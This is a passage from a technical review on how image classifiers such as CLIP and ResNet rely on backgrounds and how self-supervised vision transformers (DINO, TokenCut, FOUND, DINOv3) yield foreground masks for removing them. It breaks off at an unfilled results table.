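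These percentages probably overstate the dependence. An image counts towards them if just one cell predicts the correct class, but in these networks each cell contributes only 1/49 of the final score, so the classifier might well give the covered image a different label. The cover itself can also cause cells to predict the hidden object. ResNet-50 predicted "garden spider" in the background of 33.3% of the intact spider images and 66.7% of the covered ones. Karjauv erased the spider from one image with a generative model, and the cells on the web then correctly predicted "spider web". When he added the cover to this spiderless image, some of those cells switched to "garden spider", whatever the cover's colour, so the web alone was not responsible for that prediction.

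### Models that never trained on the benchmark

Some large pretrained models can classify images zero-shot, meaning without any training on the task. CLIP does this by comparing an image's vector with the vectors of several text descriptions and choosing the closest. Such a model hasn't learned how the Waterbirds training set pairs birds with scenes, so any dependence on the background comes from its earlier training or from the text descriptions it is given. Published zero-shot scores on Waterbirds vary widely.

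| Model | How it chooses an answer | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-bigG/14 | closer of the two class names | 31.5% |
| SAM 3 | class name with the larger mask | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | written answer, told to ignore the background | 70.6% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | closest bird species, then its group | 72.9% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | closest bird species, then its group | 83.6% |

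The first three scores come from Roder and Schweighofer. In the same experiments, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds reached 74.9%. The last two scores come from *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025).

The two vision-transformer versions of CLIP differ by 52 points, and size can't be the reason, because the larger model has the lower score. The wording of the descriptions is a more likely cause. Roder and Schweighofer compared each image with the bare class names. The word "waterbird" names a habitat, and captions that use it presumably accompany pictures of water, so a landbird in front of a lake may be a reasonable match. Rubinstein and colleagues used "A photo of X" for every species in the original bird collection, then sorted the winning species into land or sea birds. A mallard then only has to look more like a duck or a gull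 than like a sparrow, and confusing two kinds of gull doesn't count as an error. The researchers also supplied the knowledge of which species are waterbirds. The two models had different training data too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

A third evaluation, in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), falls between these results. OpenAI's CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water and 70.1% on land, a difference of 18.2 points. It classified 99.1% of landbirds correctly on land and 90.5% on water, a difference of 8.6 points. The background clearly affects this model, though much less than the score of 31.5% suggests.

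SAM 3, a segmentation model, outlines whatever a text prompt names. Roder and Schweighofer prompted it with each of the two class names and predicted the class whose mask covered more of the image. If it outlines the same bird for both prompts, tiny differences in area decide the answer, so SAM 3's low score is weak evidence about how much it depends on backgrounds. Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which gives written answers to questions about images, did much better, but its prompt included an instruction to ignore the background. Without that instruction, its performance dropped significantly.

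Results on the Spawrious dataset are also evidence against a general failure of CLIP. Spawrious consists of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of landscape, with different pairings in training and testing. Roder and Schweighofer again used bare class names with the same CLIP model. Its worst-group accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 92.4% over six versions of the test, and in three of them CLIP beat every method trained on the data. They attribute this to the many dog pictures in CLIP's training data and to weaker links between breeds and landscapes. The names may matter here too, since "corgi" isn't associated with a particular terrain.

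### Unusual habitats or harder photographs

Waterbirds and Spawrious are artificial, and the debate about real photographs has centred on one dataset, CounterAnimal. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) introduced it to find the backgrounds that mislead CLIP. Wang, Lin and colleagues downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife sightings, removed poor ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32, on all the remaining photographs. They kept only the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each of these, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

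| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | snow | 97.6% | grass | 70.9% |
| Flamingo | water | 79.7% | sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | sky | 87.8% | tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | earth | 56.9% | hand | 17.0% |

The overall accuracy of the model used for the selection fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. All 20 of the other CLIP models in the main comparison also did worse on the hard group, by 9 to 24 points. The drops were smaller for larger models and for models trained on carefully filtered data, but more data of the same quality didn't reliably help. Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP models. Wang and colleagues concluded that CLIP had learned background shortcuts from its web data and that its training objective offers no extra protection against them.

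The differences may have another explanation, because they sorted the photographs by a model's accuracy, which depends on anything that makes a photograph hard to classify. A change of habitat often changes the animal's appearance as well. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, and a vulture in a tree may be further away or partly behind branches. Testing other models on the same photographs can't rule this out, because a half-hidden bird is hard for all of them. Chance matters less. If both groups were of average size and had a true accuracy of 70%, chance would produce a difference of more than 5 points about a third of the time, but almost never the vulture's 46.

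Rubinstein and colleagues tested this with OCCAM, a procedure that cuts out the object with a segmentation model and classifies only that part. If the habitat caused the whole difference, both groups should be equally easy once the background is removed. With CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap between them fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, leaving more than half of it unexplained by the visible scene. The researchers conclude that the easy photographs may be inherently easier by about 8 to 10 points. For two of the best CLIP models, the gaps of about 10 and 6 points hardly changed.

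They also report that the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points with AlphaCLIP, a CLIP variant that receives the mask as an extra channel beside the colours. This is much weaker evidence for their conclusion. AlphaCLIP still receives the whole background, and the mask only indicates where to look, so the remaining gap could be because it still uses the background. Rubinstein and colleagues make a similar point about Waterbirds, where masks helped AlphaCLIP less than cutting out the bird helped ordinary CLIP.

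Even the 8.5-point figure only roughly separates the effect of background from that of difficulty. The procedure enlarges the cut-out animal to fill the frame, which also removes differences in size. It then uses the correct label to choose among the candidate masks, which makes classification easier in both groups. Some of the 6.5 points that disappeared may therefore be unrelated to the habitat.

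A second reanalysis, *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025), reaches a still lower estimate. It tested which parts of each photograph supported the answer of a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, by grouping similar patches, blocking the network's attention to one group at a time and measuring how much the match between image and label weakened. An error counted as background-driven if the important regions lay mainly outside the animal. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background drove only 6.23% and 7.26% of those errors. Background-driven errors therefore occurred in 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, which explains about 1.4 of the 14.5 points between the two error rates. In most of the errors, the model confused similar animals, such as labelling a jaguar "cheetah".

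This count probably misses some influence of the background. Suppose the spots on a cat's coat fit both a jaguar and a cheetah, and dry grass leads the classifier to choose "cheetah". The coat still provides most of the match with the chosen label, so the method would attribute the error to the foreground. Removing the background can detect this kind of influence, which attribution maps often miss. The true share for CounterAnimal plausibly lies between the two estimates, from a tenth to a little under half of the gap, though the estimates come from different CLIP models.

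The claim that ImageNet classifiers are more robust than CLIP also depends on which cues are tested. Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds because a CLIP model failed on them, and they acknowledge that this biases the dataset towards CLIP's weaknesses. By contrast, *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP on misleading visual cues that included 50 known artefacts of existing datasets, and found it more robust than linear classifiers. Each type of model seems to do worse on the correlations in its own training data.

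Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset, COVAR, that varies the scene while keeping the animal fixed. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and had an image-editing model place every object in 20 different settings. CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the edited images than on the originals, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Backgrounds drove 15.6% of errors, compared with 6.7% on CounterAnimal. The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* (2026) reports a human rating of 4.86 out of 5 for how well the editing preserved the objects. But COVAR has no equivalent of ImageNet-9's Mixed-Same images, so the 23.8-point drop includes any harm from the editing itself.

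Object size had a clearer effect. When Agarwal and colleagues shrank the objects, the background-driven share of errors roughly doubled for most of the 18 models they tested, for example from 15.6% to 33.9% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. A smaller object gives the network less information to weigh against the background. Larger patches may also increase the share, since each one mixes more of the object with its surroundings. With shrunken objects, the share was 50.7% for a model with 32-pixel patches and 30.5% for one with 16-pixel patches and the same training data. Moayeri and colleagues likewise found that vision transformers with larger patches were relatively less sensitive to the foreground.

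## How a pretrained vision transformer yields a map of the foreground

A vision transformer trained without labels provides two signals about where the object is. The first is how much attention its class token gives to each patch. The second is the similarity between patch vectors, which is usually higher within the object, or within the background, than between the two. The earliest maps used only attention. Of the two best-known later methods, TokenCut uses similarity and FOUND combines both signals.

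### Why attention concentrates on objects

Caron and colleagues reported the effect in 2021, when they introduced DINO. To measure it, they took the class token's attention in the last layer and kept the highest-weighted patches that together held 60% of the total weight. They compared the resulting mask with a ground-truth mask by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two masks share divided by the total area they cover together. For example, if a mask of 30 patches and an object of 40 patches share 25, the IoU is 25/45, or 56%. On PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of everyday photographs, a small DINO transformer scored 45.9% with its best head. The same architecture trained on ImageNet labels scored 27.3%, not far above a random baseline of 22.0%.

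DINO's training objective suggests a reason. Let g₁ and g₂ be the two large crops of an image and V the set of all its crops, large and small. Pₜ and Pₛ are the outputs of the teacher and the student, normalised to probabilities over K units that have no assigned meaning. Training minimises

Σ_{x in {g₁, g₂}} Σ_{x′ in V, x′ ≠ x} H(Pₜ(x), Pₛ(x′)),  with H(a, b) = −Σₖ aₖ ln bₖ.

The two networks could make this loss tiny by giving the same output for every image. To prevent this, DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's output, which stops a single unit from dominating for all images, and sharpens the output, which stops it from spreading evenly over all units. The outputs then have to match between crops of one image and still vary between images.

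The most useful content for this task appears in most crops of an image but in few other images. In ImageNet photographs, this is often the main object, because people tend to center it. Grass may also appear in every crop of a cow picture, but it appears in so many other pictures that it is less useful for identifying this one. Predicting a label, by contrast, only requires enough information to name the class, and the grass may be sufficient to identify a cow.

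This account is plausible, but Caron and colleagues did not test what causes the effect, and later comparisons suggest that matching crops is less essential than it implies. *Teaching Matters* found that several other self-supervised methods produce attention masks about as good as DINO's, including MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. CLIP and networks trained on labels produced much worse masks in their late layers, but the masks from their early and middle layers were closer in quality to the self-supervised ones. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) splits DINO's loss into a part that compares large crops with each other and a part that compares small crops with large ones. Its title indicates that the first part is enough for semantic features to emerge.

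The choice of training images probably matters too. People selected ImageNet's photographs to show particular objects, so a network trained on them benefits from human judgement even without labels.

### From several heads to one map

A small DINO transformer has six attention heads in its last layer, and each produces a map. One map may highlight the cow's head and another its legs or a second animal. The simplest way to combine the maps is to average them and apply a threshold, as *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) describes.

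Another way is to choose one head. *Unsupervised Object Localization in the Era of Self-Supervised ViTs* (Siméoni, Zablocki and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such methods, describes two versions. Researchers can pick the head that does best on a dataset with ground-truth masks, which reintroduces some human labelling. Or they can pick a head separately for each image, for instance the one whose mask overlaps most with the other heads' masks.

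The survey reports that predicting a box from the map of a selected DINO head gave a CorLoc of 45.8% on PASCAL VOC 2007. CorLoc is the share of images in which the predicted box has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box of any object. The attention is especially noisy in complex scenes, so *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) analyses all the network's heads instead of relying on the class token in the last layer. TokenCut does not use the class token.

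### TokenCut

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *TokenCut*, treat an image as a graph with one node per patch and split the graph in two. They first run a DINO transformer and take the last layer's key vector for each patch, written vᵢ. They then compute the cosine similarity S(vᵢ, vⱼ) for every pair of patches and turn it into an edge weight:

Eᵢⱼ = 1 if S(vᵢ, vⱼ) ≥ 0.2, and 0.00001 otherwise.

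The small value keeps the graph connected. For two groups of patches A and B, let C(A, B) be the sum of all edge weights between them, and let V be the set of all patches. The normalised cut of a split is

Ncut(A, B) = C(A, B)/C(A, V) + C(A, B)/C(B, V).

A low value means that the two groups have weak links to each other relative to all their links. Without the denominators, cutting off a single patch with few links would often give the lowest value.

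Suppose an image has four patches, where patches 1 and 2 show a cow and patches 3 and 4 show grass. The similarity is 0.9 between two patches that show the same thing and 0.1 between a cow patch and a grass patch. For clarity, the example uses these similarities as edge weights and leaves out each patch's similarity to itself. The total weight of the edges at each patch is then 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1.

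| Split | C(A, B) | C(A, V) | C(B, V) | Normalised cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.36 |
| {1} and {2, 3, 4} | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.33 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.82 |

The correct split has by far the lowest normalized cut value. By symmetry, each of the four remaining splits has the same value as one of the last two rows. TokenCut's threshold changes similarities of 0.9 to 1 and 0.1 to 0.00001, which brings the correct split's value close to zero, while the value for isolating one patch is still 1.33.

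Four patches allow only seven splits, but a 480 × 480 image has 900 patches and far too many splits to check. TokenCut therefore uses a standard approximation in which each patch gets a real number yᵢ instead of a fixed side. With dᵢ = Σⱼ Eᵢⱼ, and D the matrix that has these sums on its diagonal, the numbers come from solving

(D − E) y = λ D y.

The smallest λ is 0, and its solution gives every patch the same number, so it can't separate them. TokenCut instead uses the second eigenvector, which is the solution for the second-smallest λ. In the example, this is y = (1, 1, −1, −1) with λ = 0.4/1.1 = 0.36, the same value as the normalised cut. TokenCut puts the patches whose values in y are above average in one group and the rest in the other.

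This does not yet identify which side is the object, because exchanging A and B leaves the normalised cut unchanged, and (−1, −1, 1, 1) solves the equation just as well. Wang and colleagues treat the side containing the largest absolute value of y as the foreground, because they expect a salient object to have fewer links to the rest of the image. In the four-patch example, all the absolute values are 1, so the rule does not determine which side is the foreground.

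Adding two more grass patches breaks the tie. The links of each cow patch now total 1.3, and those of each grass patch total 2.9. The solution has to satisfy Σᵢ dᵢyᵢ = 0, so if the cow patches get the value 1, the grass patches get −(2 × 1.3)/(4 × 2.9) = −0.22. The rule correctly selects the cow. But if the cow filled four patches and the grass two, the values would swap and the rule would select the grass. It therefore tends to choose the side with less total connection, which is often the smaller one. Real images don't always follow this pattern. Wang and colleagues show large objects that TokenCut finds but a similar method, Deep Spectral Methods, confuses with the background.

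If the chosen side consists of several separate regions, TokenCut keeps only the one containing the largest absolute value. An optional last step uses pixel colours to move the blocky outline towards visible edges.

TokenCut's CorLoc on VOC 2007 was 68.8%, compared with 61.9% for LOST, an earlier method that starts from the patch with the fewest links and adds similar ones. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.2 using annotated datasets, but this gave little advantage, since values from 0 to 0.3 all gave scores between 67.4% and 68.8%. The pretraining mattered much more, as TokenCut found the object in only 2.4% of the images when it used a transformer of the same size trained on ImageNet labels. Searching for the split with the lowest normalised cut gave a slightly lower CorLoc (67.3%) than splitting at the average, so a better solution to the graph problem isn't necessarily a better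 outline of the object.

### FOUND

Siméoni, Sekkat and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Object Localization*, reverse the approach. Their method, FOUND, looks for the background and treats everything else as foreground. It starts from a seed, the patch that receives the least attention from the class token. If Aₚᵢ is the attention that patch p receives in head i, the seed is

s = argmin_p Σᵢ wᵢ Aₚᵢ.

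The weight wᵢ gives more influence to heads that concentrate on few patches, because the background stands out more clearly in them. With Sᵢ for the number of patches whose attention in head i is at least the average over all heads,

wᵢ = ln(Σⱼ Sⱼ / Sᵢ).

If the counts for all heads sum to 240, a head with 20 such patches gets a weight of 2.5 and a head with 60 gets 1.4.

FOUND then compares every patch with the seed, using key vectors f that it has weighted by head in the same way:

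background(p) = 1 if cos(fₚ, fₛ) ≥ 0.3, and 0 otherwise.

Inverting this mask gives a rough first estimate of the foreground. Its IoU was 63.7% on ECSSD, a test set of 1,000 photographs with ground-truth masks.

The second stage trains a small segmentation head on top of the frozen DINO network. It reduces each patch's features φₚ to one number and converts that into a probability of being foreground,

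mₚ = σ(u·φₚ + b),

where σ is the logistic function and u and b are learned. The head has only 770 learned parameters. Training uses about 10,500 photographs but none of their ground-truth masks. For the first 100 steps, the head learns to predict the inverted masks after an edge-aware filter has smoothed them:

L_f = −Σₚ [tₚ ln mₚ + (1 − tₚ) ln(1 − mₚ)],

where tₚ is 1 if the smoothed mask marks the patch as foreground. A second loss of the same form uses a smoothed version of the head's own output as the target, but only if the two overlap by more than 50%. After 100 steps, FOUND drops the first loss and adds a term that pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1. The whole training takes 500 steps.

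Training a linear head on DINO's features, with only the rough masks as targets, raised the IoU on ECSSD from 63.7% to 80.7%. Many of the masks' errors differ from image to image, and the head has too few parameters to memorise thousands of them, so it mostly learns what the masks have in common. The improvement also shows that a linear rule can largely separate foreground from background in DINO's features.

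### How accurate the maps are

The table gives each method's IoU, in percent, on three standard test sets for salient objects, without any further refinement of the output. Siméoni and colleagues collected the scores in their survey. SEMPART, the most recent method in the table, trains a transformer layer to predict normalised cuts and another small network to sharpen the outlines.

| Method | Trains on unlabelled images after DINO | ECSSD | DUTS-TE | DUT-OMRON |
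|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOST | no | 65.4 | 51.8 | 41.0 |
| TokenCut | no | 71.2 | 57.6 | 53.3 |
| FOUND | yes | 80.7 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
| SEMPART | yes | 85.5 | 74.9 | 66.8 |

An IoU of 80.7% still leaves visible errors. If a mask has the same area as the object, it misses about 11% of the object and includes an equal area of background. At an IoU of 57.8%, it misses about 27%. Both IoUs are averages, so they may come from a mixture of good masks and complete failures.

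Refining the edges helps TokenCut more than FOUND. Applying the same edge-aware filter to both methods' maps raises TokenCut to 77.2% and FOUND to 81.3% on ECSSD. On DUT-OMRON, TokenCut is slightly ahead after filtering, with 61.8% against 61.3%. The filter can also make a map worse, for example by removing part of a dog's leg.

The bird photographs used to make Waterbirds are comparatively easy to segment. On the original photographs, TokenCut had an IoU of 74.8% without refinement and 79.5% with refinement, and MOVE, which trains a segmenter by moving objects within images, reached 85.8%. In Waterbirds, the cut edges and the difference in lighting between bird and scene could make the birds easier or harder to find.

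FOUND is also much faster than TokenCut because it doesn't compute an eigenvector for each image. Siméoni and colleagues measured 80 images per second for FOUND, including the time to run the DINO network, and 0.4 for TokenCut. Wang and colleagues, who developed TokenCut, reported a higher speed for it of about three images per second on different hardware.

### What the methods assume, and where they fail

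TokenCut assumes that an image contains one prominent object that differs from a reasonably uniform background. It fails when the most prominent thing is not the object of interest, and Wang and colleagues show an example of this failure. High scores on saliency datasets don't rule out the problem, because annotators masked the objects that stand out, whether or not a classifier's label would name them.

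FOUND assumes nothing about the number or size of objects, but it needs the background to resemble its seed. Suppose a cow stands in a meadow under a clear sky and the seed is a patch of sky. If the other sky patches have a similarity of 0.7 to the seed, the meadow 0.2 and the cow 0.1, the first stage marks both the cow and the meadow as foreground. The trained head can correct some of these errors, since meadows will be background in many other images.

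When an image contains several objects, TokenCut returns only one region. It may miss one of two overlapping objects, and partly hidden objects also cause errors. The methods often merge animals of the same species into one region because their patch vectors are so similar. This is harmless for a foreground prior if the label applies to both animals, but a cow next to a horse is harder to handle.

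MaskCut extends TokenCut to find more objects by applying it repeatedly. After each mask, it reduces the edge weights of the patches found so far to a tiny value, so that the next cut has to separate something else. It does this three times per image. The fixed number is a weakness because the method cannot determine how many objects there are.

Patch size makes small objects harder to map. A bird 20 pixels wide covers little more than one 16-pixel patch, and the neighbouring patches contain much background. On COCO, which has more and smaller objects per picture than VOC, TokenCut's CorLoc was 58.8%, compared with 72.1% on VOC 2012. Smaller patches do not reliably help, since changing from 16-pixel to 8-pixel patches lowered TokenCut's score slightly on VOC and raised it slightly on COCO.

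The survey describes TokenCut and FOUND as working reasonably well on datasets of camouflaged objects, even though a moth on bark has nearly the same colour and texture as its surroundings, which should make the similarities less informative. Presumably the methods still work because DINO's features encode more than colour and texture. How difficult it is to find objects cut off by the frame depends on the method. The survey reports that FOUND can locate objects at the edge of the image or partly outside it. SelfMask discards candidate masks that span the full width or height of the picture, to avoid selecting the background, but this rule would also discard a correct mask of a cow that fills the frame.

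### Artefact tokens and registers

DINOv2's features are better than DINO's for many tasks, but LOST found far fewer objects with them. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) traced the problem to a small number of patch tokens with unusually large norms, or vector lengths. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but about 2.4% had norms above 150 and were typically around ten times as long as the others.

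The unusual tokens appeared mainly in uniform background areas, at patches that looked almost the same as their neighbours. They developed around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training and only in the three largest of six model sizes. Darcet and colleagues tested what these tokens contained by training linear models on single tokens.

| Information in one token | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
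|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting the patch's own position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Error at reconstructing the patch's own pixels | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| Accuracy at naming the type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |

A high-norm token holds less information about its own patch than other tokens do, and much more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to recognise patches with little useful content and uses their tokens to store global information. Similar tokens appear in CLIP-style models and in transformers trained on labels, so the original DINO is an exception.

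These tokens can cause errors in a foreground map because they appear in empty background areas, such as sky or lawn. The class token attends to them strongly, which produces bright spots in those areas. Their vectors also differ from those of ordinary background patches, so a method based on similarity may treat them as a separate object.

To fix this, Darcet and colleagues gave the network other places to store information by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input sequence. The registers start from learned values and correspond to no part of the image, and the network discards them at the end. A single register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, and the standard choice of four increases computation by less than 2%. In DINOv2, the high norms moved entirely to the registers.

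With registers, LOST's CorLoc on VOC 2007 rose from 35.3% to 55.4% for a DINOv2 model, still below the 61.9% that LOST reached with the original DINO. Artefacts therefore accounted for much of DINOv2's low score, though probably not all of it. For a transformer trained on labels, CorLoc rose from 11.7% to 27.1%, but for a CLIP-style model it fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

Retraining a large network just to add registers takes a lot of compute. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) instead identifies the neurons that create the high-norm tokens and edits those neurons' activations, which removes the outliers from an already trained network.

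### What DINOv3 changed

DINOv3 already had four registers, but Siméoni and colleagues found a different problem during long training runs. After about 200,000 steps, segmentation got worse while classification kept improving. The lengths of the patch vectors stayed stable, but more and more unrelated patches became similar to each other, and patch tokens became more similar to the class token. The patch tokens were losing information about their own location in favour of information about the whole image.

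Their solution, Gram anchoring, preserves the similarities between patches. Let X_S be a matrix whose rows are the patch vectors of the network in training, scaled to length 1, and X_G the same matrix from an earlier checkpoint with cleaner maps. The product of such a matrix with its own transpose, the Gram matrix, contains the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. The added loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two Gram matrices:

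L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖².

The individual vectors can still change as long as their similarities stay the same. In the four-patch example, suppose long training raises the similarity between cow and grass from 0.1 to 0.5. The matrix contains eight such entries, so the loss is 8 × 0.4² = 1.28. With TokenCut's threshold of 0.2, all the edges would have weight 1, so the edge weights would no longer distinguish the cow from the grass.

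Siméoni and colleagues added this loss only after a million training steps, and it still repaired the patch features within about 10,000 more. The score on ADE20K, a segmentation benchmark, rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the earlier checkpoint processed the images at twice the resolution. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed.

TokenCut was also tested on several networks, with its similarity threshold adjusted for each. DINOv2 again did badly, while DINOv3 did better than both of its predecessors, improving CorLoc on VOC 2007 by 5.9 points. This is a modest gain for a network with 6.7 billion weights, given that the small DINO transformer has 21 million. The smallest of the DINOv3 models trained to imitate the large one also has 21 million.

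Gram anchoring may not have the same effect in every network. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) used an original DINO model as the reference and found that anchoring helped a medium-sized transformer match corresponding points between views of an image. In a larger transformer, anchoring did not consistently improve this matching, but it made the appearance of individual patches easier to recover from the deep layers.

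### Segmenters trained on masks

The main alternative to these maps is a network trained on segmentation masks. Segment Anything (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, was trained on 11 million images with about a billion masks. It outlines whatever the user indicates with a prompt, which can be a point, a box or a rough mask. SAM 3 also accepts text. High-quality entity segmentation (HQES) is trained on detailed masks drawn by people and divides an image into all its objects and regions without a prompt or a list of classes.

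| | DINO with FOUND | SAM | HQES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks used in training | none | about 1 billion | masks drawn by people |
| Input besides the image | none | a prompt | none |
| Output | one foreground map | an outline of the prompted object | outlines of all objects and regions |

The mask-trained models usually draw finer boundaries, but they don't identify which region is the foreground. HQES may return the cow, a fence, the grass and the sky as equally valid regions. Selecting the foreground then requires other information, and Rubinstein and colleagues used the correct label in their CounterAnimal reanalysis. DINO-based methods roughly locate the foreground without this extra information. The two approaches can be combined by using a coarse map from FOUND as SAM's prompt. SAM may then correct the outline, but a more precise outline doesn't help if the map marks the wrong object.

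It is hard to compare the accuracy of SAM and FOUND directly, because a prompt already gives SAM much of the answer that FOUND has to find. The survey does compare networks that segment objects without prompts. CutLER, which trains on masks produced by MaskCut, had an average precision of 22.8 on frames from UVO, a varied collection of videos. Two networks trained on COCO's human-made masks scored 31.0 and 38.0. Average precision penalises both missed objects and false detections, and here a detection counted only if it overlapped a true mask by more than half.

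Label-free maps take much less computation to set up. Caron and colleagues trained a small DINO model in about three days on two servers with eight graphics processors each, and FOUND's head can be trained on one processor in about two passes through its training images. If the classifier's backbone is itself a DINO model, classifying the image already produces the attention map. SAM and HQES add a second network, although researchers who need masks only during training can compute them once and store them. Segmentation scores do not measure whether the finer outlines also make a classifier more robust.

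## Removing the background at the input or inside the network

A foreground map can remove the background at two points. Early masking deletes it from the image before the network processes it. Late masking lets the network process the whole image, then deletes the background positions from its final features. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on photographs of birds and found early masking more robust in nearly all tests, probably because the last layer's features at the bird's position also carry information about the background.

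### Where the mask goes

Let h be the backbone, which turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, and g the classification head, which averages these vectors over the grid and applies a linear layer. With x for the image and m for the mask, early masking computes

y = g(h(x ⊙ m)),

and late masking computes

y = g(h(x) ⊙ m′),

where y holds the class scores and m′ is the mask shrunk to the size of the feature grid. With early masking, the backbone receives an image with a black background. With late masking, it receives the full image, and the mask acts only on its output.

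DINO's attention map is available only after the network has processed the image, so late masking is convenient. Early masking needs the map in advance, which usually means a second pass through a network. But the late mask is often coarse. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, reduces a 224 × 224 image to a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels and many cells at the bird's edge contain both bird and background.

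### Early masking in a transformer

In a vision transformer, black patches still produce tokens, and the other tokens still attend to them. A stricter version of early masking excludes the background patches from the computation. Let sᵢ be 1 if token i belongs to the foreground and 0 if it belongs to the background. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, add a matrix M to the attention scores in every layer:

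Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V,

Mᵢⱼ = −∞ if sᵢ = 0 or sⱼ = 0, and 0 otherwise.

Q, K and V contain the query, key and value vectors of all tokens. Since exp(−∞) = 0, a foreground token gives zero weight to every background token, and its weights on foreground tokens sum to 1. Suppose a token on a cow's flank gives weights of 0.5 and 0.3 to two cow patches and 0.2 to a grass patch. With the mask, the weights become 0.625, 0.375 and 0.

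The class token counts as foreground, so it can collect information from the object. Any register tokens also attend only to the foreground. The mask has to apply in every layer, because the cow tokens could otherwise take in information about the grass in an unmasked layer and pass it on in later layers.

The background tokens no longer affect the output, so an implementation can drop them to save computation. For an image with 196 patches, of which 30% are foreground, Aniraj and colleagues estimate 17.5 billion operations for an ordinary pass and 5.3 billion for a second pass over the roughly 60 foreground patches. Images in a batch keep different numbers of tokens, so the shorter sequences must be padded with dummy tokens, which the attention mask also excludes.

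Even this version doesn't remove the background completely. Patches on the outline contain some background pixels, and the shape of the mask can also carry information.

### Two leaks in late, soft masks

Many attention-based classifiers apply a late mask with continuous weights instead of zeros and ones. Background information can then reach the classification head in two ways.

The backbone mixes background information into the foreground tokens before a late mask is applied. Suppose each cow token gives 80% of its attention to cow patches and 20% to grass patches, and each grass token does the reverse. If attention were the only operation, the share of grass in a cow token would be 20% after one layer, 32% after two and 39% after three, and it would approach 50%. A perfect late mask removes all the grass tokens, but the cow tokens keep their share of grass. In a real transformer, each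 layer adds its result to the token's existing vector, which slows the mixing.

The other leak comes from the softmax weights, which are positive at every position, so the background's weight never reaches zero. If 46 foreground patches each have a relative weight of 1 and 150 background patches each have a relative weight of 0.02, the background supplies 3/49 of the total, or about 6%.

iFAM, a 2025 model by Aniraj and colleagues, avoids both leaks. One transformer finds the foreground, and a second classifies the image using the attention mask described above. The mask is binary, and a jump from 0 to 1 gives no useful gradient for training. The model therefore computes its output with the binary mask and its gradients with the continuous weights from which the mask is derived, a technique called the straight-through estimator.

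The table shows the effect of changing one part of iFAM at a time. In the bird test, the model classifies images of birds on replaced backgrounds into 200 species. In MetaShift, the training images show dogs mostly outdoors and cats mostly indoors, while all the test images are indoors.

| Version | Birds, replaced backgrounds | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86.1% | 88.6% |
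| Continuous instead of binary masks | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| Second transformer frozen | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| No second transformer (late masking) | 76.0% | 75.5% |

Late masking hurt performance far more than continuous weights did. Removing the second transformer also removes a fine-tuned backbone, since most of the first one stays frozen. But the version with a frozen second transformer still performed much better than late masking, so fine-tuning explains only a small part of the difference. The test of continuous weights is less informative because iFAM's training already pushes them close to 0 or 1. A raw attention map, which fades gradually from object to background, could leak considerably more background information.

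### The same birds on other backgrounds

In 2023, Aniraj and colleagues trained classifiers to identify 200 bird species using 5,994 photographs from CUB, the collection from which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds. They then tested the classifiers on other CUB photographs and on the Waterbirds versions with replaced backgrounds. Random guessing would score 0.5%.

The researchers produced the masks with Mask2Former, a supervised segmenter they trained on CUB's ground-truth masks. Its average Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true masks divided by the sum of their areas, was 96% for birds on their original backgrounds and 92% on replaced backgrounds (IoUs of roughly 92% and 85%). The experiments therefore measure how much very good masks help, and label-free maps may do worse.

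The table gives accuracy on the replaced backgrounds for two backbones of similar size, a DINOv2 vision transformer (ViT-B) and a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet.

| Backbone | No masks | Late masking | Early masking |
|---|---|---|---|
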